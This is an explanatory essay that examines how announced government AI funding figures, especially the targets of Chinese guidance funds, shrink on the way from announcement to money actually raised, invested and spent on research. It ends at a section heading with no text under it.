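# How Reliable Are Announced Government AI Funding Figures as Evidence of National Capability?

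## What an announced figure counts, and the steps between announcement and spending

Governments support artificial intelligence (AI) with research grants, purchases, loans and state-backed investment funds, and usually announce this support as one large round sum. In May 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced a fund of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, for the AI industry. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found $138 million of 2018 spending in China's national research programmes that matched what the US federal government counts as AI research.

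The $138 million came from three central-government programmes, not from the Tianjin fund. Colvin and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government), call it a lower bound because China publishes too little about the rest of its research budget to search it. The true total was surely higher. Press coverage in 2019 had already compared Tianjin's sum with the US federal AI research budget, to America's disadvantage. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures for Research*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) objected that the fund did not appear to be an annual sum, a research budget, central-government money or money already paid out.

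An announced figure is the sum a government states in public when it launches a fund, plan or budget. Analysts and politicians often cite these figures as proof of national strength in AI, which assumes both that the government spends the money and that spending shows capability, meaning what a country's researchers, firms and agencies can build and run. Budget records and fund accounts can show whether a government spent the money, but not what the country got for it. A government may spend every dollar it announced and end up with little, while another country does well on a small public budget because private firms pay.

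### The stages of a commitment

Money passes through several stages on its way from a minister's speech to a researcher's salary, and it can stall at any of them.

| Stage | What has happened | Announcements that usually report it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A leader or a strategy document has named a sum | Summit speeches, national strategies, budget requests |
| Target | A sponsor has set up a fund and fixed the total it hopes to gather | Launches of Chinese guidance funds |
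| Raised capital | Investors have committed money to the fund, though they may not have paid it in | Fund managers' later statements, industry databases |
| Budget line | A legislature has voted the money | Annual budgets and spending laws |
| Legal obligation | An agency has signed a contract or grant that binds it to pay | Award notices |
| Payment | Money has left the government or the fund and reached a recipient | Accounts, often a year or more later |

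No single sum goes through all six steps. An investment fund has to raise its money, so it moves from a target to raised capital to payment. A government budget needs a vote instead of fundraising.

China's best-known AI announcements are for guidance funds. A government body sponsors such a fund with part of the money and raises the rest from others, and the fund buys shares in companies in favoured industries. *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that an agency typically creates the fund, sets a fundraising target and contributes part of it. The figure announced at launch is therefore the target. The funds raise the money later and tend to fall short of the target. By early 2020, by CSET's count, they had raised 4.76 trillion yuan against registered targets of 11 trillion. The managers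 then still have to find companies to invest in, sometimes through one or more layers of sub-funds.

American announcements come from the budget, where the law separates four stages that headlines often confuse. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) defines them. An authorization permits a programme and sometimes caps its funding, but normally supplies no money. An appropriation provides the legal authority to commit money. An obligation is a binding agreement to pay, and an outlay is the payment. The president's budget request comes before all of these, and Congress may approve, change or ignore it. So a bill that "authorizes" a billion dollars for AI usually provides no money, and a figure in the president's budget is a proposal.

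The lag between spending authority and payment is large even across the whole federal government. The president's 2027 budget recommends $8,346 billion in new authority, of which agencies would pay out $6,526 billion that year and leave $1,820 billion for later years. They would also pay out $1,567 billion that year from authority granted earlier. Pensions, health benefits and interest make up much of these totals and are paid quickly. Research and construction money can take longer to go out, because Congress often gives agencies several years to commit it and contractors are paid as they work. Some money is never spent because Congress cancels it, as it did in 2025 with $9.4 billion it had already appropriated.

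European announcements are often further from payment. A mobilisation target adds expected private investment to public money. In *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Keseru (2026) find that headline numbers also mix in budget ceilings, private pledges and guarantees. (Under a guarantee, the public budget covers a lender's losses, so it pays out only if the loans or investments go bad.) The stages can be far apart, as in one scheme they describe, the second round of the European Tech Champions Initiative. The European Investment Bank and its sister fund have committed €1.25 billion of their own money. The scheme's target is €15 billion, and its backers project up to €80 billion of investment once other investors join, which is 64 times the committed sum. AI is only one of the sectors the scheme covers. Any of these three figures can be quoted accurately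 if its stage is named.

Official tables of government research budgets can also mix figures from different stages of the budget process. The international guide to counting research and development (R&D), meaning work to create new knowledge or new applications of it, is the Frascati Manual, maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its chapter on budgets, *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), splits the path from forecast to payment into seven stages and classes the first four, up to and including the legislature's initial vote, as the government's "intentions". It suggests basing final statistics on the final vote, with any changes made during the year, rather than on obligations or payments, because payment data arrive late. It also notes that some countries report payments, others authorisations and others obligations, and asks only that each country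 stay with its choice.

### From a headline to a year of research

Someone who wants to know how much AI research a fund announcement pays for in a year has to apply several discounts in turn:

*annual AI research spending = announced figure × share raised × share invested that year × AI share × research share*

The share raised is raised capital divided by the target. The share invested that year is the fraction of raised capital that managers put into companies in those twelve months. The AI share is the fraction of that investment that an analyst classifies as AI, and the research share is the fraction of the AI money that companies use for R&D rather than sales staff, rent or factory floors. Calculating what the state itself paid also requires the public share of the fund, because other investors supplied the rest.

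A hypothetical fund has a target of 100 billion, in any currency, but raises only 50 billion. Its managers invest a fifth of that, or 10 billion, in a given year. AI companies receive 4 billion, and the rest goes to robots, chips and cloud computing. The AI companies spend half of their share, or 2 billion, on research. The government provided half of the fund's money, so its own contribution to that research is 1 billion. A fund manager could publicly defend each of these reductions, but the final figure is a hundredth of the original target.

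Most of these factors don't apply to a budget line. If a legislature votes 2 billion for AI research and agencies pay out half of it in the first year, the state has spent 1 billion on AI research, the same amount it spent through the fund whose announced figure was fifty times larger.

Of the factors that together reduce the invented fund's announced total by 99 percent, only the share raised measures a shortfall against what the sponsor announced. The yearly factor spreads the money over time, and at that pace the state's 1 billion a year adds up to 5 billion over five years. The remaining factors sort the money by use and by owner, so which of them apply depends on the question. The 4 billion figure suits a question about how much fresh capital AI companies received in the year, while the 1 billion figure suits a comparison with a national research budget.

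The share spent on research is the hardest to determine. A fund that buys shares in a company doesn't usually tell it how to use the cash, and Colvin and colleagues remark that the money could just as well go to marketing or janitorial services. The OECD excludes equity investments from government R&D budgets altogether because the government gets an asset in return. Under that rule, the hypothetical fund adds nothing to the state's research budget, however much research the companies do.

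The share of spending that goes to AI is usually an estimate too. Analysts can classify projects one by one, but when the records are too thin for that, they use a proxy. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues multiply broad spending totals by coefficients such as the AI share of a country's patents. This is workable, but it assumes that AI's share of spending is similar to its share of patents.

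Small errors also compound. If each of the five factors in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, so that the fund might have raised anywhere from a third to three-quarters of its target, the answer would range from about 0.13 billion to 7.6 billion. That range is wide enough to make decimal places pointless, but all of it is far below 100 billion. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) applied a similar chain to real guidance funds and reduced $628 billion of targets to between $2 billion and $8 billion of AI business investment in 2018, only a fraction of it research. They urge readers to take only rough orders of magnitude from their estimates of research spending, which is about the right use for any number built this way.

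### Why two accurate figures may still not compare

Suppose both figures are correct, and both describe money that has gone out of the door. They may still measure different things.

The most common mismatch is in the period covered. Most guidance funds plan to spend their capital over up to ten years, while a national research budget covers one. Colvin, Babou and colleagues compare Tianjin's fund with all research spending in China in 2017, by companies and government together, which came to $260 billion. If the fund were a single year of research spending, one city would be putting about 6 percent of the national total into one subject. That is unlikely enough to justify checking the fund's terms.

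Announced figures also come from different levels of government. Tianjin's counterpart is an American state or city, so comparing its fund with the US federal budget compares local money with central money. Adding the levels together can count money twice, because a central ministry's grant to a province can appear in both budgets. The OECD tells statisticians to exclude such transfers, along with outside income. If a state laboratory has a budget of 10 million and 3 million of that is contract research for someone else, only 7 million counts. Fund announcements have no such rule, and anyone who adds a guidance fund's target to the targets of the sub-funds it pays into counts some of the money twice.

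Announced figures can also combine public and private money. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts AI investment in the European Union in 2023 at €257 billion, of which €69 billion was public. Quoting the total as government investment overstates it almost fourfold. In China, the line between public and private money is itself unclear. The part of a guidance fund that doesn't come from the sponsor's budget is called "social capital" in Chinese, and much of it comes from state-owned companies and banks. Colvin and colleagues treat state-owned companies as businesses because they see no way to work out what fraction of such a company's spending is the government's. Another analyst could reasonably count all of these companies' money as public and get a much larger state contribution from the same fund.

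Some announcements contain no new money. In 2018 the European Commission set out to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from two EU programmes over 2021 to 2027. Warso and Keseru found that the same figure, from the same programmes, was presented years later as a new milestone of the Commission's Apply AI Strategy. Each announcement may be accurate, but adding them together counts the same money twice.

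The €1 billion a year and the €69 billion both describe public AI investment in Europe, and they differ mostly because of their scope. The smaller figure covers two programmes run by the Union itself. The larger, from the OECD, covers public spending across all 27 member countries and uses a broad definition of AI investment, which includes the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, staff training, and a share of spending on hardware, software and telecommunications equipment. Neither figure is wrong, so politicians can cite a respectable source whether they want Europe to look weak or strong.

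The last step is currency conversion, which sometimes changes a figure considerably. Reuters valued Tianjin's 100 billion yuan at $16 billion, while Colvin, Babou and colleagues used the OECD's average exchange rate for 2017 and got closer to $15 billion. The difference is several times larger than the $138 million of research that the later search found.

The larger choice is between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity, which converts currencies by what they buy in their own countries. Suppose a dollar exchanges for 7 yuan, but 3.5 yuan buy in China what a dollar buys in the United States. A budget of 70 billion yuan is then worth $10 billion at the market rate and $20 billion at purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity is better for researchers' salaries, because a Chinese laboratory pays Chinese wages. The market rate is right for imported chips, which are priced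 on the world market. A budget that covers both has to be converted using both rates, but announcements rarely give the split between salaries and chips.

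## How Chinese provinces and cities arrive at their fund sizes

Tianjin's 100 billion yuan was a target, which a Chinese city can set without having most of the money. For *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) drew on hundreds of Chinese-language documents, including audit reports and interviews with fund managers. They found that most sponsors plan to raise 70 to 80 percent of the target from other investors. A city that can spare 5 billion yuan and plans to supply a quarter of the target can therefore announce a fund of 20 billion.

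Most of these funds are limited partnerships, the usual legal form for private equity everywhere. One partner, either a state-owned manager or a professional investment firm, runs the fund and chooses its investments. The other partners commit a sum when they sign and typically pay it later, as the manager calls for it. A new fund's registered capital is therefore the total its partners have promised to pay.

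Sponsors often have to offer other investors favorable terms. Some give up their own returns or agree to absorb the other investors' losses. Some have gone further and guaranteed those investors a return, an arrangement that Chinese researchers call "debt disguised as equity". Money raised with such a guarantee adds to the fund's size on paper, but it is closer to a loan to the local government than to an investment in a technology company.

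Some funds have raised their social capital entirely from the state. In the first phase of the national chip fund, the Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent and an arm of the China Development Bank 23 percent. The state tobacco company held another 14 percent, and no private investor took part, according to a Chinese commentary that Luong and colleagues translated. Across China's private-equity market, state-affiliated investors' share of committed capital rose from just under 79 percent in 2021 to more than 90 percent in 2025, according to commercial data reported by Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*.

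### One yuan in several funds

Many guidance funds invest in companies only through sub-funds. A parent fund puts its capital into the sub-funds, each of which has its own manager and raises its own outside money. Suppose a city puts 2.5 billion yuan into a parent fund, other investors supply three-quarters of the money at each layer, and the parent passes all its capital to its sub-funds. The parent fund would then total 10 billion yuan, and the sub-funds would total 40 billion.

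| Layer | From the layer above | From other investors | Total size | City's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent fund | 2.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 10 billion | 25% |
| Sub-funds | 10 billion | 30 billion | 40 billion | 6.25% |

The city can now say that 2.5 billion of public money has mobilised 40 billion. To get the total, divide the city's money by the product of the shares that each layer gets from the one above, here 2.5 / (0.25 × 0.25). A third layer on the same terms would raise the total to 160 billion and reduce the city's share to under 2 percent.

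The two-layer case has only 40 billion, because the sub-funds' total already includes the parent's 10 billion. An analyst who finds both layers in a database and adds them gets 50 billion. With three layers, the same mistake gives 210 billion instead of 160 billion.

Real funds multiply public money much less than this. *政府引导基金的抉择* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a securities analysts' report on the choices facing guidance funds, estimates that the two layers together turn one yuan of budget money into about four, compared with sixteen in the example. A city would get this fourfold increase if half of the money at each layer came from the level above, instead of a quarter.

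Shanghai publishes enough detail to check one layer of its fund structure. In January 2026 its three parent funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI, selected 17 sub-funds. The parent funds plan to use 4.71 billion yuan to support a combined size of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The six AI sub-funds account for about 1.57 billion of the 4.71 billion, with an "amplification factor" of about 5.8, which implies a total size of roughly 9 billion. The factor appears to be a sub-fund's total size divided by the parent fund's contribution, so other investors would add about 4.8 yuan for each yuan from the parent.

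The city also says that the three parent funds have so far invested about 41 billion yuan and drawn in nearly 200 billion of social capital. The second figure is about 4.9 times the first, almost exactly the ratio of 22.89 to 4.71, which suggests that the 200 billion may be the total size of the sub-funds, including the city's 41 billion.

Shandong province also counts investment made outside its funds. By October 2023 its main guidance fund had paid in 20.4 billion yuan and taken stakes in 140 sub-funds, the news site Huanqiu reports. Total investment in projects came to 180.9 billion, and officials credited the fund with another 499.6 billion of "social investment", more than 24 times what it had paid in. Nobody can say how much of that companies would have spent anyway. The mobilised money was not necessarily private, either. Shandong's 2018 audit, which Luong and colleagues cite, found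 that government money and provincial state-owned enterprises made up about 81 percent of the contributions to four provincial funds.

National totals vary widely because there are so many ways to count. China Daily cites a data provider's figure of 1,627 government funds managing 33.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (Yang, 2025), an article on new national rules for such funds, quotes a political adviser who put the total at about 4.5 trillion yuan in more than 2,000 funds six months earlier. Counting sub-funds along with their parent funds would raise a total, but hardly sevenfold, so the larger figure probably measures something else as well.

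### What the recent headlines contain

Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that the city will supply at most 35 percent, or 7 billion yuan, and that the city and its districts together will supply at most 40 percent, which leaves at least 12 billion to come from other sources. The first phase consists of three sub-funds of 0.5 to 3 billion yuan each, or 1.5 to 9 billion in total. Officials also want a return of at least 4 percent a year, which is demanding for money meant to build up a young industry.

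Guangzhou has set several of its funds at 20 billion yuan. A municipal policy document provides for two parent funds of that size, with AI among their priorities, and in May 2026 the city announced another, for aerospace. NetEase lists other guidance funds among the aerospace fund's contributors, so some of its capital will also appear in another fund's total. It isn't clear whether the city's AI fund will draw on the two parent funds. If it does, adding up Guangzhou's announcements will count that money twice too.

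Beijing announced its fund with less detail. In February 2025 a city official described a fund of "up to" 100 billion yuan, lasting "up to" 15 years, to direct private capital into AI and robotics (Dou, *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups*). By April, Zhang (2025), in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*, had dropped both qualifiers and called it a 100-billion-yuan, 15-year fund. Neither account gives the city's own contribution or any amount that investors had registered or paid in. If Beijing supplies the customary 20 to 30 percent, it will contribute 20 to 30 billion yuan from its budget, or at most 2 billion a year over the full term.

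The national AI fund differs because it didn't have to look for investors. Its partners, the third phase of the national chip fund and a Shanghai investment manager, had registered it at 60.06 billion yuan by January 2025, according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). Zhang reports that the chip fund is the sole limited partner and provided 60 billion yuan, or 99.9 percent of the total. The headline figure is therefore a good guide to the capital behind the fund, though the registration alone isn't evidence of how much cash has arrived.

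Very little of that money was new. Nineteen state shareholders, including the Ministry of Finance and six large state-owned banks, had set up the chip fund's third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The AI fund's 60 billion is about a sixth of that. Adding the two announced figures gives 404 billion yuan, but the state had committed 344 billion. The AI fund also has 13 years to invest its money, an average of about 4.6 billion yuan a year.

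The largest headline figure is for the national venture capital guidance fund, which Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's economic planning agency, announced in March 2025. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* gave its size as $138 billion (about 1 trillion yuan) over 20 years, from local governments and private firms. The label "AI fund" overstates its focus on AI. The preliminary investment agreements at its formal launch in December 2025 also covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).

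On the day of that launch, two Chinese business outlets ran headlines with very different figures. Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* gives the hoped-for total, while Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) gives the 100 billion yuan that the central government is putting in. Both articles explain how the figures relate, but a reader who sees only one of the headlines could be off by a factor of ten.

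The registered capital falls between the two figures, much nearer the lower one. Central capital goes into a national fund company, which invests alongside other partners in three regional funds, and these in turn invest in sub-funds. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) reports that the regional funds registered 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan on 22 December, about 122 billion in total. A week later, China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put them at over 50 billion yuan each, which is presumably their target size.

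To get from 122 billion yuan to 1 trillion, the regional funds can supply only about 12 percent of the average sub-fund. One of the first sub-funds, which invests in AI and robotics and seems from its name to be in Tianjin, has an initial size of 652 million yuan. GMT8 Press reports that the regional fund for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei has committed 170 million of that, or 26 percent. At that rate, 122 billion yuan would support about 470 billion of sub-funds, less than half of the headline figure. The sub-funds would also have to be larger, since officials expect more than 600 of them and a total of 1 trillion yuan would mean an average of nearly 1.7 billion. This is only one sub-fund, and the regional funds may grow, but at their current size other investors would have to put in far more per public yuan than they did in this case.

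### Tianjin's 100 billion yuan

Tianjin had announced an even larger sum a year before its AI fund. In April 2017 the city launched the Haihe Industry Fund, which aimed to raise up to 500 billion yuan for industries from petrochemicals to robotics. According to Caixin's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017), the city had put in 20 billion yuan, and a group of financial institutions, including several large state banks, had promised 100 billion over five years. That left close to 400 billion yuan with no named investor.

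In May 2018 a vice-mayor of Tianjin, Sun Wenkui, announced funds worth 100 billion yuan for AI. China Daily reported that 30 billion yuan would go to a sub-fund for smart devices and for modernising traditional industries. The city also promised a separate 10 billion yuan fund for "intelligent manufacturing". China Money Network's *Tianjin Sets Up $15.7B Fund-Of-Funds To Boost AI And Smart Industry* (2018) described the larger scheme as a fund of funds, so any of the 100 billion yuan that reached companies would have gone through other funds, which have their own managers and do their own fundraising.

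The two funds had different sources of money. The city's document said that the 100 billion yuan would come from financial organisations in China and abroad, private enterprises and "other market players", according to a news report reproduced in Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*. The municipal government was to finance the 10 billion yuan manufacturing fund itself. The reports of the launch name no actual investor in the larger fund and give no figure for the city's contribution to it.

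Global Trade Alert, an international database of government measures that affect trade, then listed the plan under 29 October 2018 as *China (Tianjin): Municipal government releases plan promising $14bn to artificial intelligence* (2018). At the exchange rate of the time, $14bn was about 100 billion yuan. The entry classifies the measure as a "financial grant" that took effect on the day of the announcement and ended on 31 December 2020.

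Nearly every part of that classification is misleading for someone who wants to know what Tianjin spent. A grant is money that a government gives away, but this fund was meant to raise money from others and invest it. The start date is the day the city published a three-year action plan, and the end date is probably just when the plan ends. The database exists to flag policies, not audit them, and its more recent *China (Guangzhou, Guangdong Province): Launch of CNY 20 billion Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026) correctly records an equity stake. But the database also lists that measure as "in force" from launch day, when most of the money had still to be raised.

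A plan from the Tianjin municipal government sets a target of 100 billion yuan for the size of the city's intelligent technology industry by 2020. This target is for what local companies produce, but it is the same figure as the size of the fund, so someone working quickly from a translation could confuse the two.

Some of the money from the smaller fund can be traced. China Daily's *Tianjin invests in intelligent technology to boost economy* (2020) reports that by 2019 the government had delivered 3.64 billion yuan to 911 projects under its five-year, 10 billion yuan manufacturing scheme, and had attracted 37.3 billion yuan of other investment. The city had therefore spent over a third of the promised public money in less than two years, a respectable pace for a scheme to which it had committed its own budget.

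The 100 billion yuan fund's fundraising and any payments it made cannot be traced. It may still have raised money, since a fund of funds can register under several names, and some of the money may have gone through the Haihe fund or its sub-funds. According to Taibo's *Tianjin Nankai District Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Innovation Industry Fund established* (2026), a state-owned company in Tianjin's Nankai district set up an AI fund of 1 billion yuan in May 2026, but nothing connects it to the 2018 plan. The 100 billion yuan figure is evidence of what the city hoped to attract, but there is no public basis for treating any particular part of it as spent.

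Like Tianjin, Shanghai said in 2018 that it would launch an AI fund of about 100 billion yuan, and in Shanghai's case the next step is on record. SHINE's *Shanghai to launch US$14.6b fund for AI industry* (2018) reports the original plan. *上海人工智能产业投资基金签约成立* (2019), a bulletin from Shanghai SASAC, the city agency that oversees state-owned companies, reports that when the sponsors signed the agreement in 2019, the first-phase target was 10 billion yuan and 100 billion had become the eventual size of a "fund group". The bulletin also lists two of Shanghai's existing guidance funds among the backers. Tianjin's plan may plausibly have shrunk in the same way, to a tenth of the announced sum within a year and partly from money already in other funds, but this is a guess.

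### Why officials announce large sums

Local governments in China are expected to produce their own version of each national priority, and AI became one in July 2017, when the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Tianjin officials drafted their *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which CSET has translated, expressly to carry out that plan and two other documents. By one tally, fifteen of China's 31 provincial-level governments issued AI plans within a year, and their combined industry targets for 2020 were nearly three times the national target. The origin of that tally is hard to establish, but Tianjin's target makes it believable. The State Council wanted a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, and Tianjin alone aimed for 100 billion, though it probably defined the industry more broadly.

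Local governments can gain financially by copying the central government's priorities. A government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues says that local governments see each new area of investment as a way to get more central funding. Other sources in the same collection describe officials who follow fashions and want achievements to show off. One market research firm found regions setting up AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in. Some managers there stretched the eligibility rules, so even the money that an "AI fund" invested may not have gone to AI.

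The sums also look competitive, since a local leader has little to gain from announcing a fund much smaller than a neighbour's. In 2023, according to Huanqiu, Xi'an proposed a cluster of industry funds worth at least 100 billion yuan, Anhui province a fund system of at least 200 billion, and Zhejiang province a set of funds with a target above 200 billion.

Funds also help officials attract companies. A guidance fund may require its sub-funds to invest a share of their money locally, commonly 70 percent before some cities cut it to 50 or 40. A company that wants the investment may have to move its headquarters or build a factory in the city. In 2014 the State Council cracked down on other tools officials had used to attract companies, including improper tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land. The same year it restricted off-budget borrowing by local governments, and Caixin reports that officials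 set up industrial funds partly to get round the restriction. In 2016, governments launched 444 guidance funds with targets totalling 1.3 trillion yuan, more than in the previous three years together. The property slump has since increased the pressure on budgets by cutting income from land sales, and Wei and colleagues present equity investment as a possible replacement that could rebuild the local tax base.

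A city can announce a large target without intending to deceive anyone. It may want to show companies and investors that it is serious, and the announcement may bring in some of the promised money. Cities have also mostly faced few consequences for missing their targets. State-owned enterprises take little political risk by investing in guidance funds, because they can attribute losses to following government policy, whereas they would have to answer for choosing an ordinary investment firm that lost money. A former senior official in Luong and colleagues' sources gives this as the reason state investors prefer guidance funds.

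The central government has been trying to change the incentives. In January 2025 it issued the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), which forbid governments to set up funds to attract investment, discourage multiple layers of sub-funds, and say that a government should not in principle create duplicate funds in the same field. They generally base managers' fees on money paid in or invested, so a large nominal size no longer earns a manager more. Zhang and Zhang, in *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, a credit-rating agency's summary of the new policies, report that guidelines issued in June 2026 went further. Counties and smaller areas may in principle no longer create such funds, they write, and provinces must merge those that overlap.

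Guangzhou launched its AI fund fifteen months after the rule against duplicate funds. By then, city-owned companies ran nearly 200 funds that had AI as one of their main investment areas, with a combined size of over 160 billion yuan. Those funds may fall outside the rule, which covers funds that a government sets up from its own budget.

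## How much of the announced Chinese money is raised and invested

Few Chinese cities publish how much their funds have raised, so individual funds are hard to check. The overall total is easier to check because commercial databases list each fund's target size and the capital its partners have committed. These figures show that guidance funds as a group have always raised far less than they announced, though they come closer now than in 2018.

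### Targets and raised capital

Drawing on press reports, Acharya and Arnold estimated that no more than a third of the announced money had been raised as of late 2018. Their totals for the end of that year, about $584 billion committed against targets of more than $1.7 trillion, give roughly the same share. CSET's count for early 2020 gives 43 percent. For 2022, Zero2IPO, a Beijing company that collects data on Chinese venture capital, reported 6.51 trillion yuan raised against targets of 12.84 trillion, or 51 percent.

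The newest totals are for the end of 2024, when 2,178 funds had 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026). The 2,023 funds that don't finance public-private infrastructure partnerships had raised 6.44 trillion yuan of a targeted 10.39 trillion.

| Date | Target size | Raised capital | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | over $1.7 trillion | about $584 billion | about a third |
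| Early 2020 | 11 trillion yuan | 4.76 trillion yuan | 43% |
| 2022 | 12.84 trillion yuan | 6.51 trillion yuan | 51% |
| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 10.39 trillion yuan | 6.44 trillion yuan | 62% |

The last row covers a narrower group of funds, so part of the final jump may come from the change in coverage. The earlier rise is easier to interpret. Between early 2020 and 2022, targets grew by 1.84 trillion yuan and raised capital grew by 1.75 trillion, so the shortfall increased slightly, from 6.24 trillion yuan to 6.33 trillion.

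The combined target of newly created funds peaked at nearly 3 trillion yuan in 2016 and then declined. Some cities also closed inactive funds. In 2021 Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, shut 19 such sub-funds and withdrew the 5.72 billion yuan it had promised them.

Individual funds vary widely around this average. Of the 1,849 guidance funds in Zero2IPO's database at the end of 2021, 480, or 26 percent, had completed their fundraising and reached their targets. More than 61 percent were still raising money. The share that had finished was higher in eastern and central China than in the west and the north-east. The first phase of the national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, more than the announced 120 billion.

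### Committed, paid in and invested

All of these figures for raised capital count commitments rather than paid-in money, as Wang points out for the 7.7 trillion yuan. National totals for paid-in money are much harder to find, but figures are available for Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. Yicai's *长钱重塑产业，政府基金如何完成三重转变？* (2026), an interview with the head of the city's state investment group, reports that the group's funds had more than 100 billion yuan committed and a little over 52 billion paid in at the end of September 2026. The group had invested about 47 billion yuan altogether, some of it possibly from outside the funds.

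If the whole country were like Jinan, funds that had raised 62 percent of their targets would have received only about 32 percent of those targets in cash. One city can't represent a country, and a young fund would naturally have called in less of its promised money than an old one. Still, a reader who takes "raised" to mean "received" could easily overestimate the cash received by a factor of two.

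The number of funds that have invested anything is even less certain. In Zero2IPO's records, only 633 of the 1,849 funds had made an investment by 2021, whether in a company or in a sub-fund. Three years earlier, government auditors had found that 6 of the 36 funds they sampled in 11 provinces had invested nothing. The two-thirds of funds with no investment in Zero2IPO's records probably include some that did invest, because a commercial database depends heavily on disclosed deals, while the auditors could look at the accounts. But the auditors' sample was small, and even one idle fund in six would be a lot for a policy tool of this size.

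### From $628 billion to less than $10 billion

These shortfalls occur early in the process by which announced money reaches AI companies. Acharya and Arnold tried to trace the money all the way to the companies for one year, 2018.

One estimate covers 48 guidance funds that appeared to focus on AI, strategic technologies or emerging technology, chosen from published and unpublished lists with the help of subject experts. Their targets totalled $628 billion. Assuming they had raised no more than a third of that, like guidance funds in general, they had at most $209 billion. If they had invested 20 percent of it in the year, as the national chip fund did, that would have been about $40 billion, of which 5 to 20 percent, or $2 billion to $8 billion, would have reached AI business.

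Every step rests on an assumption, and the errors don't all go in the same direction.

The selection of 48 funds was generous, because their targets made up more than a third of the national total and few of them can have been mainly about AI. But the method leaves out any AI investment by the other thousand or so funds, which matters because nearly all government funds hold stakes in some AI companies.

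The one-third fundraising rate may be too high or too low. Several of the 48 funds, including Tianjin's and Shanghai's, were only a few months old and had probably raised very little. But some centrally backed funds raise everything they announce. Using the early 2020 rate of 43 percent instead would increase the result by about 30 percent.

The chip fund's pace of investment is probably too fast to assume for other funds. It had invested 81.8 billion yuan by the end of 2017, three and a half years after its launch. Acharya and Arnold put that at 61 percent of its initial capital. It is 68 percent of the 120 billion yuan target and 59 percent of the 138.7 billion the fund eventually raised. The fund therefore invested between 17 and 20 percent a year. Chip factories can absorb billions at a time, and about two-thirds of the fund's investments had gone to chip manufacturing by 2019. A fund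 that buys small stakes in software start-ups would find it hard to invest that quickly. Most guidance funds plan to invest over periods of up to ten years, or about 10 percent a year, and the national AI fund's 13-year schedule implies less than 8 percent.

The AI share is the part of Acharya and Arnold's estimate with the least evidence. They found that several percent of central research grants went to AI and assumed that guidance funds put in about twice that share. Later data suggest a higher figure. Wang writes that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports 23 percent for the same years, so the two figures are probably not independent evidence.

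Beraja and three fellow economists used a broad definition of an AI firm. They counted any Chinese company whose registered business description included words such as "artificial intelligence", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". This gave about 1.4 million firms, which on average had produced less than one piece of software each by 2023. The firms that government funds backed averaged nearly 20, so the 23 percent of the funds' money that went to AI firms didn't go to inactive companies. But it does include a lot of investment in businesses that an AI researcher wouldn't recognise as AI. By the same definition, private investors put 21 percent of their money into AI, so government funds were only slightly more focused on it.

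The AI share of research funding in Acharya and Arnold's sample depends heavily on how AI is defined. It rose from 3 to 13 percent when they counted robotics and "smart" systems as AI. They rounded the top of this range down to 10 percent before doubling it. Doubling 13 percent would have given 26 percent, close to what Beraja and colleagues found.

The table shows the 2018 estimate with one or more of these assumptions changed.

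| Assumptions | AI investment in 2018 |
|---|---|
| As published | $2–8 billion |
| 43% of targets raised | $2.7–11 billion |
| 10% of capital invested per year | $1–4 billion |
| 23% of investment goes to AI | about $10 billion |
| All guidance funds, 23% to AI, 20% invested per year | about $27 billion |
| All guidance funds, 23% to AI, 10% invested per year | about $13 billion |

The last two rows start from the $584 billion that all guidance funds had raised by the end of 2018. They are the strongest challenge to the published range because they would mean that companies with some connection to AI received more than $10 billion a year from guidance funds. A separate comparison of AI spending by the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), the part of the Institute for Defense Analyses that produced the $138 million research figure, gave a lower upper bound of $6 billion for guidance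 funds' investments in 2018.

Even $27 billion is about 4 percent of the $628 billion that Acharya and Arnold started with, and less than 2 percent of the total of all the targets. It also includes other investors' money. If sponsors supplied 20 to 30 percent of the capital, as they commonly plan to, the published range includes between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion of budget money.

### How $912 billion can also be true

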